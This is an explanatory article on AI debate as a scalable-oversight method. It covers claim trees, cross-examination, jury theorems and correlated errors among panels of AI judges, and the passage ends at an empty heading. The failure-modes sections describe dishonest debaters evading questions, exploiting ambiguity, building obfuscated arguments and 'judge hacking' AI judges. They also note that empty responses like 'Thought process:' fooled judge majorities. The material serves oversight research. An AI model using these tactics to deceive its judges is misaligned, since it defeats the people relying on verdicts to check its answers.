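# Reducing judge error in AI debate with more judges and larger claim trees

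## What does a debate ask of its judge, and how do judges go wrong?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people checking their work. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who picks a winner. Developers can use the verdict to check an answer or as the reward for training the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They were worried that ordinary training on human feedback works only as long as the people giving the feedback can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good.

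In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The reward is zero-sum (one debater gains exactly what the other loses), so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Both debaters may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. The method assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment. If the assumption holds, a debater trained to win should learn to tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

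The judge sees very little of the subject, because a debate follows one line of argument until it reaches a statement the judge can decide. In one of the 2018 examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches, weather and much else, but the debaters never discuss them. The judge can still infer something about the parts that weren't discussed. If a strong opponent looked for the weakest point, attacked it and failed, the rest is probably sound too. Beth Barnes, who ran OpenAI's later debate experiments, pointed out in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that this inference is only as good as the opponent.

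### One prime too many

A claim tree lays this structure out with the main claim at the top and supporting claims below it. Each supporting claim is split further until the judge can decide the resulting claims, called leaves, directly. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, uses a toy dispute about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The right answer is eight, but the dishonest debater says nine.

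In each round, the debaters back their positions with a few supporting claims and then object to parts of each other's arguments. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. The debate then recurses on one of the challenged objections, which becomes the subject of the next round.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection | Primes in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine primes up to 20 | There are eight | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 |
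| 2 | Five primes up to 10 | There are four | 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| 3 | Two primes between 5 and 10 | There is one | 7 |

A debater who falsely claims that there are nine primes up to 20 can count the four between 10 and 20 correctly, but must then claim five up to 10. If they also count 2, 3 and 5 correctly, they must claim two primes between 5 and 10, where the only one is 7. If a total is wrong, at least one of its parts is wrong, so there is a false claim at every level of the tree, down to a leaf small enough to check by hand. Whoever wins the leaf wins the debate, and the judge never has to look at the numbers above 10. Irving and colleagues describe the same halving for ranges too big to count. A million numbers would take about twenty halvings, and the judge would only have to add, subtract and test a single number.

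The debaters choose where to recurse. Barnes told Filan that a judge would be guessing which branch to pick, whereas the debaters know which mistake is real. In a later version of the rules, a debater gives up a small part of its score for the right to choose. An honest debater regains those points on reaching the flaw, but a dishonest one can keep giving up points to recurse through a sound argument and never regain them.

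Under the 2019 rules, the judge also had to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. The judge therefore looks for evidence of a lie in one narrow claim, which should be easier than weighing two long cases against each other. This still takes attention, an understanding of the words in the claim, and a willingness to be talked out of a first impression.

### What happened when people tried it

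Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role. Experts stood in for the AI systems, one defending the correct answer and the other an answer that was clearly worse. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought and little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it stays the same). The team set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts, with at most ten minutes for the judge to read and decide. They chose this target over a statistical edge above some baseline because they wanted honesty to have an advantage plain enough for the participants to feel, and because it was quicker to measure.

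The early debates were free text, in alternating statements of up to 350 characters. The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They rushed, and the quality of their judgments remained a worry even after the team screened for clever workers. The team then brought in very able, motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on a debate, six times as long as the target allows. The debates still did not work reliably, so haste was not the whole problem.

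The team changed the rules as it went, so this was not a controlled trial, and Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for it. But it worked well as a way to find out how debates fail, and much of the later research on debate starts from the problems the team found.

Crowd workers again gave low-quality verdicts in the 2020 follow-up, *Debate update*, which used judges hired through Positly, another recruitment service. Barnes and Christiano attribute this at least partly to inattention or weak critical reasoning. They introduced a screening test that required judges to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition was meant to exclude judges who already knew the physics, because they could give the right answer without the debate and their verdicts would not show whether debating helped.

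### Five kinds of failure

These trials and later work suggest sorting bad verdicts by five causes: inattention and noise, shared bias, ambiguity and evasion, obfuscated arguments, and persuasion learned in training.

Inattention is the most familiar kind of judge error, and the best count of it comes from a different set of human debates. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports debates between people about short stories that the judge could not read, apart from quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, where a single adviser argues for one answer that is right half the time. The researchers tagged every wrong verdict with its causes, often more than one. In 38% of the mistaken debates the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge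 had stopped after a single round. These percentages are rough because the 154 debates produced only about two dozen mistakes.

The most common tag, at 46%, was that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. This error is the debater's, not the judge's, so adding judges does not fix it.

Careless errors matter less than they seem to if they are random. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. That is reasonable when verdicts serve as a reward signal across a very large number of debates, but errors don't average out when a developer uses one verdict to check one answer.

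Judges err systematically when they share a bias. Irving and colleagues already worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one agrees with its conclusion. In the story debates, 29% of the mistakes involved a dishonest debater appealing to a judge's false intuition. Those judges had no strong opinions about the stories beforehand, so the share could well be higher on questions people care about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that debating contested factual claims raised accuracy by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7% among sceptical judges who had started out wrong.

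A judge's general beliefs can also bias their verdict on a more specific claim. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) built their questions around this effect in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. For example, a judge who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will be inclined to accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, and to reject the true statement that it constrained an existing market. Every judge who holds the general belief will lean the same way on the specific question.

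Dishonest debaters defeated OpenAI's able judges through evasion. They ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or answered with a new question to regain control of the exchange. Some broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Ambiguity is similar to evasion, and it proved harder to remove.

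An obfuscated argument is a large argument for a false conclusion, with a few flaws that neither debater can locate. It is a problem for the honest debater before it is one for the judge. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot say which claim to attack, so the debate cannot recurse into the flawed claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes the danger as splitting an easy problem into subproblems that are hard or even intractable. Barnes and Christiano proposed fixes for the other problems on their list but not for this one.

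The OpenAI trials could hardly have shown persuasion learned in training, because their debaters were people who played a modest number of games. An AI debater is rewarded for winning over a great many debates, so it learns whatever wins. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses rather than by giving better answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied training with rewards from an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and note that convincing such a judge is often easier than solving the task. A trained debater can learn to exploit a quirk that leads a judge to only a few wrong verdicts when the debaters are human.

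### Ambiguity and cross-examination

To counter evasion, the OpenAI team introduced fixed rounds, explicit claims, and recursion on one objection at a time. Ambiguity then became the main obstacle. In one debate about floating ice, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice together with the trapped air, in which case the displacement does not change, or the ice alone, in which case it does increase. But an increase in the ice's displacement doesn't show that the water spills, because the water level depends on the total displacement.

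So the debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when the opponent attacked the claim that displacement increases, and the whole object when the opponent attacked the step from displacement to spilling. Each defence held up under the meaning it used. The judge could not simply penalise vagueness, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters is vague as well.

Barnes and colleagues dealt with this through cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has not seen the rest of the debate and cannot tell which branch of the argument the question will be used for. Suppose the question is whether the iceberg's displacement includes the air. If the copy gives the same answer every time, the honest debater attacks whichever part of the argument that answer makes false. If the answers vary,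 the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main exchange and takes almost none of the judge's time.

The prime-number debate also depended on cross-examination. When asked what "between 5 and 10" meant, the dishonest debater chose greater than 5 and at most 10. That range contains only one prime, 7, so the claim of two primes was false. Including 5 would have made the claim true, but the honest debater could then have objected that the total counted 5 twice, once in each half. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate's current context and making the opponent commit to whether a proposition is true or false. In theory, cross-examination also widens the class of problems that a debate can settle.

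More judges would not have caught the contradiction in the iceberg exchange. It lies between two branches, and the debate follows only one of them. A hundred judges would each have seen a claim that was true in the sense the debater was then defending, and they would have been right to accept it. More claims would not have helped either, because they would use the same ambiguous words, and the team expected that separating a small piece of an argument from its context would itself create ambiguity. Even a direct request for clarification during the debate is weak, because the debater who answers already knows which branch needs defending, whereas cross-examination removes that knowledge.

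There is little evidence that it works in practice. The team found it promising in several examples, but nobody can save a copy of a person, so human debaters had to backtrack in good faith whenever an answer surprised the other side. A second scheme had a teammate who had seen only the early rounds give the answer, but it was still untested in 2019. An evasive debater can also reject every reading it is offered, although the honest side can then show the judge the refusal. The team also suspected that the game has no stable equilibrium, since each debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies.

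### More judges or a larger tree

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, they listed a majority vote of randomly chosen judges among the possible answers to belief bias, along with giving more weight to people who judge well. A panel combines several judges' verdicts on the same question, which helps to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

The other remedy is to break the dispute into a larger tree of smaller claims, which makes each judgment easier without adding judges. A tree can be larger in three ways, each with a different effect.

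A deeper tree has more rounds of recursion. For example, the dispute over whether there are one or two primes between 5 and 10 could go another round, to whether 9 is prime, which makes the leaf easier to judge but the path to it longer. A wider tree has more claims at each split, such as four blocks of five numbers instead of two blocks of ten. It reaches small pieces in fewer rounds, but everyone has more claims to keep track of at once. Both kinds of tree are still a single argument whose conclusion holds only if every part holds.

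A tree can also grow by adding a separate route to the same conclusion, one that uses none of the first route's claims. For example, the primes up to 20 can also be counted by crossing out the other numbers. Of the nineteen numbers from 2 to 20, nine are even numbers above 2, and two of the rest, 9 and 15, are multiples of 3, which leaves eight primes. A mistake in the counting by halves would not affect this result. Barnes and Christiano regard a large argument as trustworthy if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or so robust that it is "correct unless it has many flaws". Separate routes can provide that robustness, provided they don't share a mistake. If both counts treat 1 as a prime, they will agree on the wrong answer, nine.

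### Trees and transcripts

Most recent experiments use no claim tree. The debaters write in turn, and the judge reads the whole exchange and decides who was right. Anthropic's debate update of autumn 2023 explains this choice, as part of an agenda developed with New York University. The debate is one linear dialogue, and nobody directs the judge to a single crux. This should make the process less brittle, since the verdict doesn't depend on a single leaf. The drawback is that some questions take an extreme amount of effort to resolve, and others may be impossible to resolve. A debate may also end undecided, so a judge facing a confusing exchange does not have to rule on it.

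Michael and colleagues ran their story debates in this linear form. The judge chose when to stop, and the debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words. They note that earlier debate experiments used one judge per debate, which is why evidence on panels is so recent.

Adding rounds to a transcript gives the judge more to read, whereas deepening a tree replaces the question with a narrower one. Extra rounds can still help. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in the story debates came after a single round, before either side could answer the other, and Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for at least one more. But nothing in a linear exchange forces the debaters to narrow their disagreement, and in OpenAI's free-text debates they often just repeated slightly different versions of their most compelling point. Accuracy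 figures from linear debates are therefore fairly direct evidence about panels, since several people can read a transcript as easily as one, but at best indirect evidence about larger claim trees.

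## When does combining several judgments cancel their errors?

The argument for a panel goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published the first jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges decide by majority between two answers, one of them correct. Condorcet's theorem requires every judge to have the same chance of being right, which must be above one half. It also requires the judges to be independent, so that learning that one of them was right doesn't change the chance that the others were. Under these conditions, a larger panel is right more often than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100% as judges are added.

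If each of K judges is right with probability p, the chance that exactly m of them are right is

C(K, m) p^m (1 − p)^(K − m)

where C(K, m) is the number of ways to pick m judges out of K. Adding this up for every m above K/2 gives the accuracy of the majority. For three judges the sum is 3p² − 2p³. Judges who are each right 70% of the time therefore reach 78.4% as a majority of three, 83.7% as a majority of five and 90.1% as a majority of nine.

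By the same arithmetic, a majority vote makes accuracy worse when each judge is usually wrong. If nine judges are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right only about 38% of the time, because voting amplifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong. A small improvement in each judge from debate can therefore produce a larger improvement in the majority. If a debate raised each judge's accuracy from 45% to 55%, the accuracy of the majority of nine would rise from about 38% to 62%.

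The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that adding members who are much less competent than the existing ones can make a panel worse. For example, if two judges who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 74.4% of the time, less often than the best judge alone.

The theorem gives the majority's accuracy before anyone has voted, but once the votes are in, the margin also affects how likely the majority is to be right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate this for independent advisers. A panel of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when it splits 8–6. Each vote of margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 7/3, so a margin of two is equally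 reliable in a panel of 14 and a panel of two. A split does not mean the panel has failed. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases.

### Judges who err together

Judges who vote in secret without conferring may still not be independent, because common influences can make them wrong on the same questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and methods, and conditions such as a noisy room. Judges on a debate panel have at least one influence in common, since they all read the same transcript.

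The error correlation, r, measures how far judges are wrong on the same questions. Score each judge 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. If every judge has error rate e, each score has variance e(1 − e), and any two scores have covariance r e(1 − e). The variance of the sum of K scores is made up of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances. Dividing the sum by K gives the average, and divides the variance by K². The average verdict therefore has variance

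(1/K) e (1 − e) [1 + (K − 1) r]

When r = 0, the variance is e(1 − e)/K, which shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. When r = 1, it is e(1 − e), the same as for a single judge. When r is between 0 and 1, the variance never falls below r e(1 − e), however many judges vote.

The average of n independent judges would have variance e(1 − e)/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

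n = K / (1 + (K − 1) r)

Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.44 count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent judges. A panel of 900 such judges would count as about 2.3, because the formula can't exceed 1/r, where r is the error correlation. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, described dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI judges and got two effective votes.

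The formula assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated, and it describes the spread of the judges' average rather than the accuracy of their majority. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves that the accuracy of a three-judge majority falls steadily as the correlation rises, in a model where the judges' chance of being right varies from question to question according to a beta distribution. For judges who are right 70% of the time, it drops from 78.4% at r = 0 to 70% at r = 1. Outside such a model, pairwise correlation alone does not determine the majority's accuracy, which also depends on how often all three judges are right together.

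### The 80% ceiling

An example shows what the correlation leaves out. Suppose 20% of questions play on a common misconception, and each judge is right with probability 0.2 on those and 0.825 on the rest. On any given question, the judges vote independently. A single judge is still right 70% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.825 = 0.7).

| Judges | 70% on every question | Easy questions (80%) | Hard questions (20%) | Easy and hard together |
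|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 82.5% | 20.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 91.9% | 10.4% | 75.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 95.9% | 5.8% | 77.9% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 98.9% | 2.0% | 79.5% |
| Very many | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Mistakes on the easy questions are random, and voting removes nearly all of them. On the hard questions, the judges all lean towards the wrong answer, so voting makes an error almost certain. The panel's accuracy therefore levels off at 80%, the share of questions that are easy. Nine judges get within half a percentage point of that limit, so a tenth would add almost no accuracy.

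Agreement is also much weaker evidence when judges share errors. If nine independent judges with 70% accuracy all agree, they are right 99.95% of the time. In the mixed example, a unanimous vote by nine judges looks the same but is right only 84% of the time, because quite often they have all fallen for the same trick.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) gives the general rule that, as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which a single vote is more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which it is equally likely to be right or wrong. Average accuracy and error correlation together don't determine these shares. The judges in the example have an average accuracy of 70% and an error correlation of about 0.30. By Liu's bounds, the accuracy of other judges with the same average and correlation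 could level off anywhere between 40.5% and 99.5%.

Almost identical judges can produce either extreme. Suppose they are always right on 40.5% of questions, always wrong on 0.5%, and right about half the time on each of the remaining 59%. If they are right very slightly more than half the time on each of those, a large enough panel gets 99.5% of all questions right. If they are right very slightly less than half the time, the panel gets 40.5%. For a panel of three, the range is much narrower, from 69.8% to 78.5%.

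Adding votes can raise accuracy at first and then lower it. If judges are right 90% of the time on three fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, one judge is right 70% of the time and a majority vote of three judges is right 72.4% of the time. But accuracy falls to 70.6% with nine judges, 66% with 25, and 60% with very large panels. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) describes this pattern for repeated calls to a language model, as well as the opposite one, in which accuracy first drops and then recovers.

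Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found a result much like the 80% example. They asked AI judges whether a piece of AI work met a specific written requirement, put each question to the same judge nine times, and took the majority answer. One judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, was right in most of its nine runs on 80.2% of the requirements for coding work and wrong in most of them on the other 19.8%. On that 19.8%, a single vote was correct 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5%, and a majority of nine never. The last figure had to be zero because the researchers sorted the requirements using the same nine runs. The judge's overall score is better evidence of the effect. Three votes raised it 0.6 points above the single-vote score, but nine votes lowered it to 3.6 points below. The other five judges gained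 between 0.6 and 4.0 points from nine votes on the coding work, mostly from the first three to five votes.

Liu offers an inexpensive way to check whether a panel of repeated calls will help, which is to ask the judge twice about each question in a set with known answers. If pairs with exactly one right verdict are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones, a majority of three is certain to beat a single vote on questions of that kind, leaving aside sampling error. Voting can still help judges that fail the check. The judges in the 80% example narrowly fail it, but they do better with three votes than with one.

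### When every judge reads the same transcript

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. Every juror sees the hair, and adding jurors doesn't make it less misleading. In their model, jurors may read the evidence differently, but each is more likely than not to read it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence, read ideally, points to the truth. In a debate, this limit depends partly on the debaters.

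A panel of judges has only the transcript as evidence. If the honest debater left out the decisive quotation, as often happened in the story debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, even a perfect reader of the transcript may pick the wrong side. A large panel can at best come close to a perfect reader. Even this depends on Dietrich and List's assumption that jurors tend towards the ideal reading of whatever evidence they have, and judges with a shared bias can lean away from that reading even when the transcript contains everything they need.

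Giving judges different evidence would raise this ceiling. If each judge read a separate debate on the same question, one debater's omission would affect only one vote. The votes would still be correlated if every honest debater overlooked the same evidence or every judge had the same bias.

### Ways to combine verdicts

Majority vote requires only the judges' verdicts. It gives each verdict equal weight, which makes sense when the judges are about equally accurate and their errors are mostly independent.

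Votes from judges with better track records can count for more. For independent judges, the best weight is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy. A judge who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39. Two judges who are right 60% of the time can't outvote that judge, because they get 0.41 each, but two who are right 70% of the time can, with 0.85 each. This weighting relies on past accuracy carrying over to the question at hand. That is doubtful in debate, because developers can check track records only on questions they can already answer, while they want to use debate for questions they can't answer.

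The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, estimates each judge's error rates without any known answers. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority verdicts, and scores every judge against them. It then recomputes the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the judges who scored well, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. This works if the judges' errors are independent given the true answer, because agreement is then evidence of accuracy.

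When judges share errors, agreement with the consensus is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. In the 80% example, each judge agrees with the consensus on 82.5% of verdicts on easy questions and on 80% of verdicts on hard ones, where the consensus is wrong. The model would estimate each judge's accuracy at about 82%, when the true figure is 70%. It would also rate a judge who saw through the misconception as unreliable and give that judge less weight. Newer methods try to model the dependence between judges directly. Kohli cites one, CARE, which reduced aggregation error by up to 25%. However, Kohli found that Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting recovered little of what the panel of nine had lost to correlation.

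Judges can also report probabilities instead of verdicts, and the panel can average them, which keeps information about confidence that a vote discards. If one judge gives the honest debater a 90% chance and two others give 45%, the honest debater loses the vote 2–1 but wins on the average, which is 60%. The method assumes that judges mean the same thing by 90%, and an overconfident judge has too much influence.

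An average can also be too cautious. Suppose three judges each start from even odds and arrive at 80%. If they relied on independent evidence, the right combined probability is 98.5%, because each judge's evidence multiplies the odds by four. If they all read the same evidence in the same way, it is still 80%. Combining their judgments therefore requires an estimate of how much the judges depend on one another, and *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a method that takes such an estimate into account.

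Discussion before voting is the only one of these methods that can change a judge's mind. A judge who noticed a contradiction can point it out to the rest, and one good argument may then correct an error that a vote would have left in place. But discussion also makes the judges' sources, and so their mistakes, more alike. Dietrich and List's result still applies, with the discussion counted as part of the evidence, so a persuasive but mistaken judge can mislead everyone. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had three small models criticise one another's verdicts before voting, and accuracy fell in every configuration they tried.

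### Christiano's reliability amplification

Christiano brought this kind of redundancy into AI alignment in 2016, under the name reliability amplification. He started from a plan to build a strong agent out of many calls to a weaker one. If each call goes badly wrong 1% of the time, a decision that needs ten calls fails nearly 10% of the time, and the failure rate grows each time the construction is repeated. In ordinary computing, the easy fix is to run the computation three times and take the majority answer.

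In Christiano's version, three copies of the agent discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and all three vote on which proposals they approve of. If each copy fails independently with probability 1%, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in 10,000. When only one fails, the two sound copies have to recognise each other's proposals as good. This is harder than counting the verdicts of a panel choosing between two debaters, because there may be many acceptable actions and sound copies may not propose the same one.

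Christiano also assumed that the three agents have roughly equal abilities. A failed agent much cleverer than the others could steer the discussion or propose something with a flaw they can't see.

The assumption that matters most for debate is that failure is unlikely on every input. Christiano modelled the agent as a mixture, sound with high probability and adversarial with some small probability. Every question is then easy, in that a single judge is very likely right, and voting makes errors rarer still. But voting makes errors more common on any question where a judge is more likely to fail than not. On the hard questions in the 80% example, one judge fails 80% of the time and a majority of three fails almost 90% of the time. Christiano treated inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, called security amplification, which voting was not meant to solve.

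## How independent are AI judges of one another?

The obvious way to assemble AI judges that fail on different questions is to choose models from different developers. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed such a panel, called PoLL, for Panel of LLM Evaluators (an LLM is a large language model). It replaced one large judge with three smaller models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. According to Kohli, PoLL outperformed single large judges on six datasets, but the comparison was with the average individual judge. A panel can beat its average member and still lose to its best one, and studies from 2026 compare panels with their best member.

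### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli's estimate of two effective votes is based on nine judges: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, and one model each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. They answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for what happened in a short story. For these three datasets, 100 people had labelled each question, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. In RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two AI answers.

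| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation. For the human-labelled datasets, Kohli sorted the questions into three levels of difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and recorded how often each judge gave each answer at each level. The simulation then drew nine verdicts independently from those rates and took the majority. The real panel scored 7 to 22 points lower than the simulated one.

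Difficulty explained only 13% to 34% of this shortfall, depending on the dataset, even with ten difficulty levels instead of three. But Kohli measured difficulty by human disagreement, and some questions that people find easy may be hard for every language model. Such questions, like the misconception questions in the 80% example, could account for much of the remaining correlation.

On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 questions and all nine were wrong on 51. If the judges were independent, the expected number of questions that all nine got wrong would be less than one. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer, so a unanimous verdict was right 90.9% of the time (290 of 319). A unanimous verdict from independent judges would almost certainly be right.

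The best single judge clearly beat the panel on three datasets and tied with it on MNLI. Removing a judge often helped. On MNLI, six of the nine possible removals raised accuracy, and removing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points. However, a developer has to know which judge is best for the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on SNLI and RewardBench, but on MNLI it was right only 68.3% of the time, 3.7 points less than the panel. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel offers some protection against a bad choice, which fits the PoLL result.

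Kohli also tried to close the gap with better ways of combining the votes. Dawid–Skene did best of the stable methods, closing 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI, but it did worse than a plain majority vote on MNLI. Weighting judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers gained at most 0.2 points on any dataset. A third method used known answers to find the weights that minimised correlated error. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but scored 2.5 points below a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

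People seem to be more independent than AI judges. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators carry as much information as four to six independent ones. But the comparison favors people, because the correct answer was by definition the one most people gave, so the human majority could never be wrong.

### Ten juries of small models

Laddha and colleagues tested small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges on a simpler task. Each judge was given a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and had to classify the solution as correct or incorrect. The questions came from eight datasets in mathematics, science and general reasoning, and each judge gave 64,824 verdicts.

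The five most accurate of 16 judges were grouped into all ten possible juries of three. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for Microsoft's Phi-4 alone, a difference of half the standard error. The other nine juries scored between 88.82% and 89.56%. If the three members of the best jury had made their errors independently, their majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time.

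Phi-4 also needs only one model call, where a jury needs three. The difference in computation is more than threefold, because Phi-4 gave its verdict in at most ten tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while one member of the best jury could reason for up to 8,192.

When groups of three models held up to five rounds of discussion before voting, they were 0.69 to 3.29 points less accurate than their strongest member judging alone. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the models little to discuss, so a confident judge that is wrong can persuade one that is right to change its answer. They tested only one discussion procedure, and discussion may work better on questions that give the models more to discuss.

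The five finalists came from only two model families, Phi-4 and Qwen 3, so the juries were not very diverse. Oddly, all five scored between 87.8% and 88.0% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, even though they were shown the correct answers. Shared blind spots could explain these similar scores, but so could mistakes in the automatic marking, which Laddha and colleagues acknowledge may misclassify some solutions. If the marking is at fault, the judges were all right on some questions counted as shared errors, and their errors are less correlated than they appear.

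### What the judges have in common

The largest body of evidence on shared errors comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared every pair among 349 models on one leaderboard, using their answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

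Kim and colleagues measured whether two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, whereas the error correlation, r, measures whether they are wrong on the same questions. When a judge has only two debaters to choose from, any two wrong judges agree automatically. The 42% and 60% are therefore evidence that models share causes of error, but they aren't values of r and don't belong in the formula for effective votes.

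Among the 349 models, pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. Both effects are small compared with the 30 points by which the average pair exceeded chance. Family also made only a small difference in Kohli's panel. Judges from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from competing companies, had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for seven judges drawn from the panel.

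A judge's accuracy seems to matter more to its independence than the company that made it. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more on their errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so their errors are concentrated on questions that other accurate models also get wrong. A panel of the most accurate judges may therefore make many of the same mistakes. Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and this trend gives no reason to expect stronger successors to be more independent.

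The usual explanation for these correlated errors is that the models were trained on much the same text. This is plausible, but how much it contributes is still unknown. Kim and colleagues compared models by company, architecture, size and accuracy, none of which directly measures the overlap in training data.

Some agreement between models comes from faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six more. In some of these cases, the models agreed because the test was flawed. Flawed questions also make accurate models look more correlated, because a model that knows the subject will reliably give an answer that is marked wrong.

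A better-documented cause is AI judges' shared tendency to reward answers that are long, well formatted or full of citations, whether or not the answers are good. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in which judges had to compare a response with the correct answer. When the response was only the words "Thought process:", a majority vote still accepted it as correct 67% of the time.

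### Subtracting a shared error

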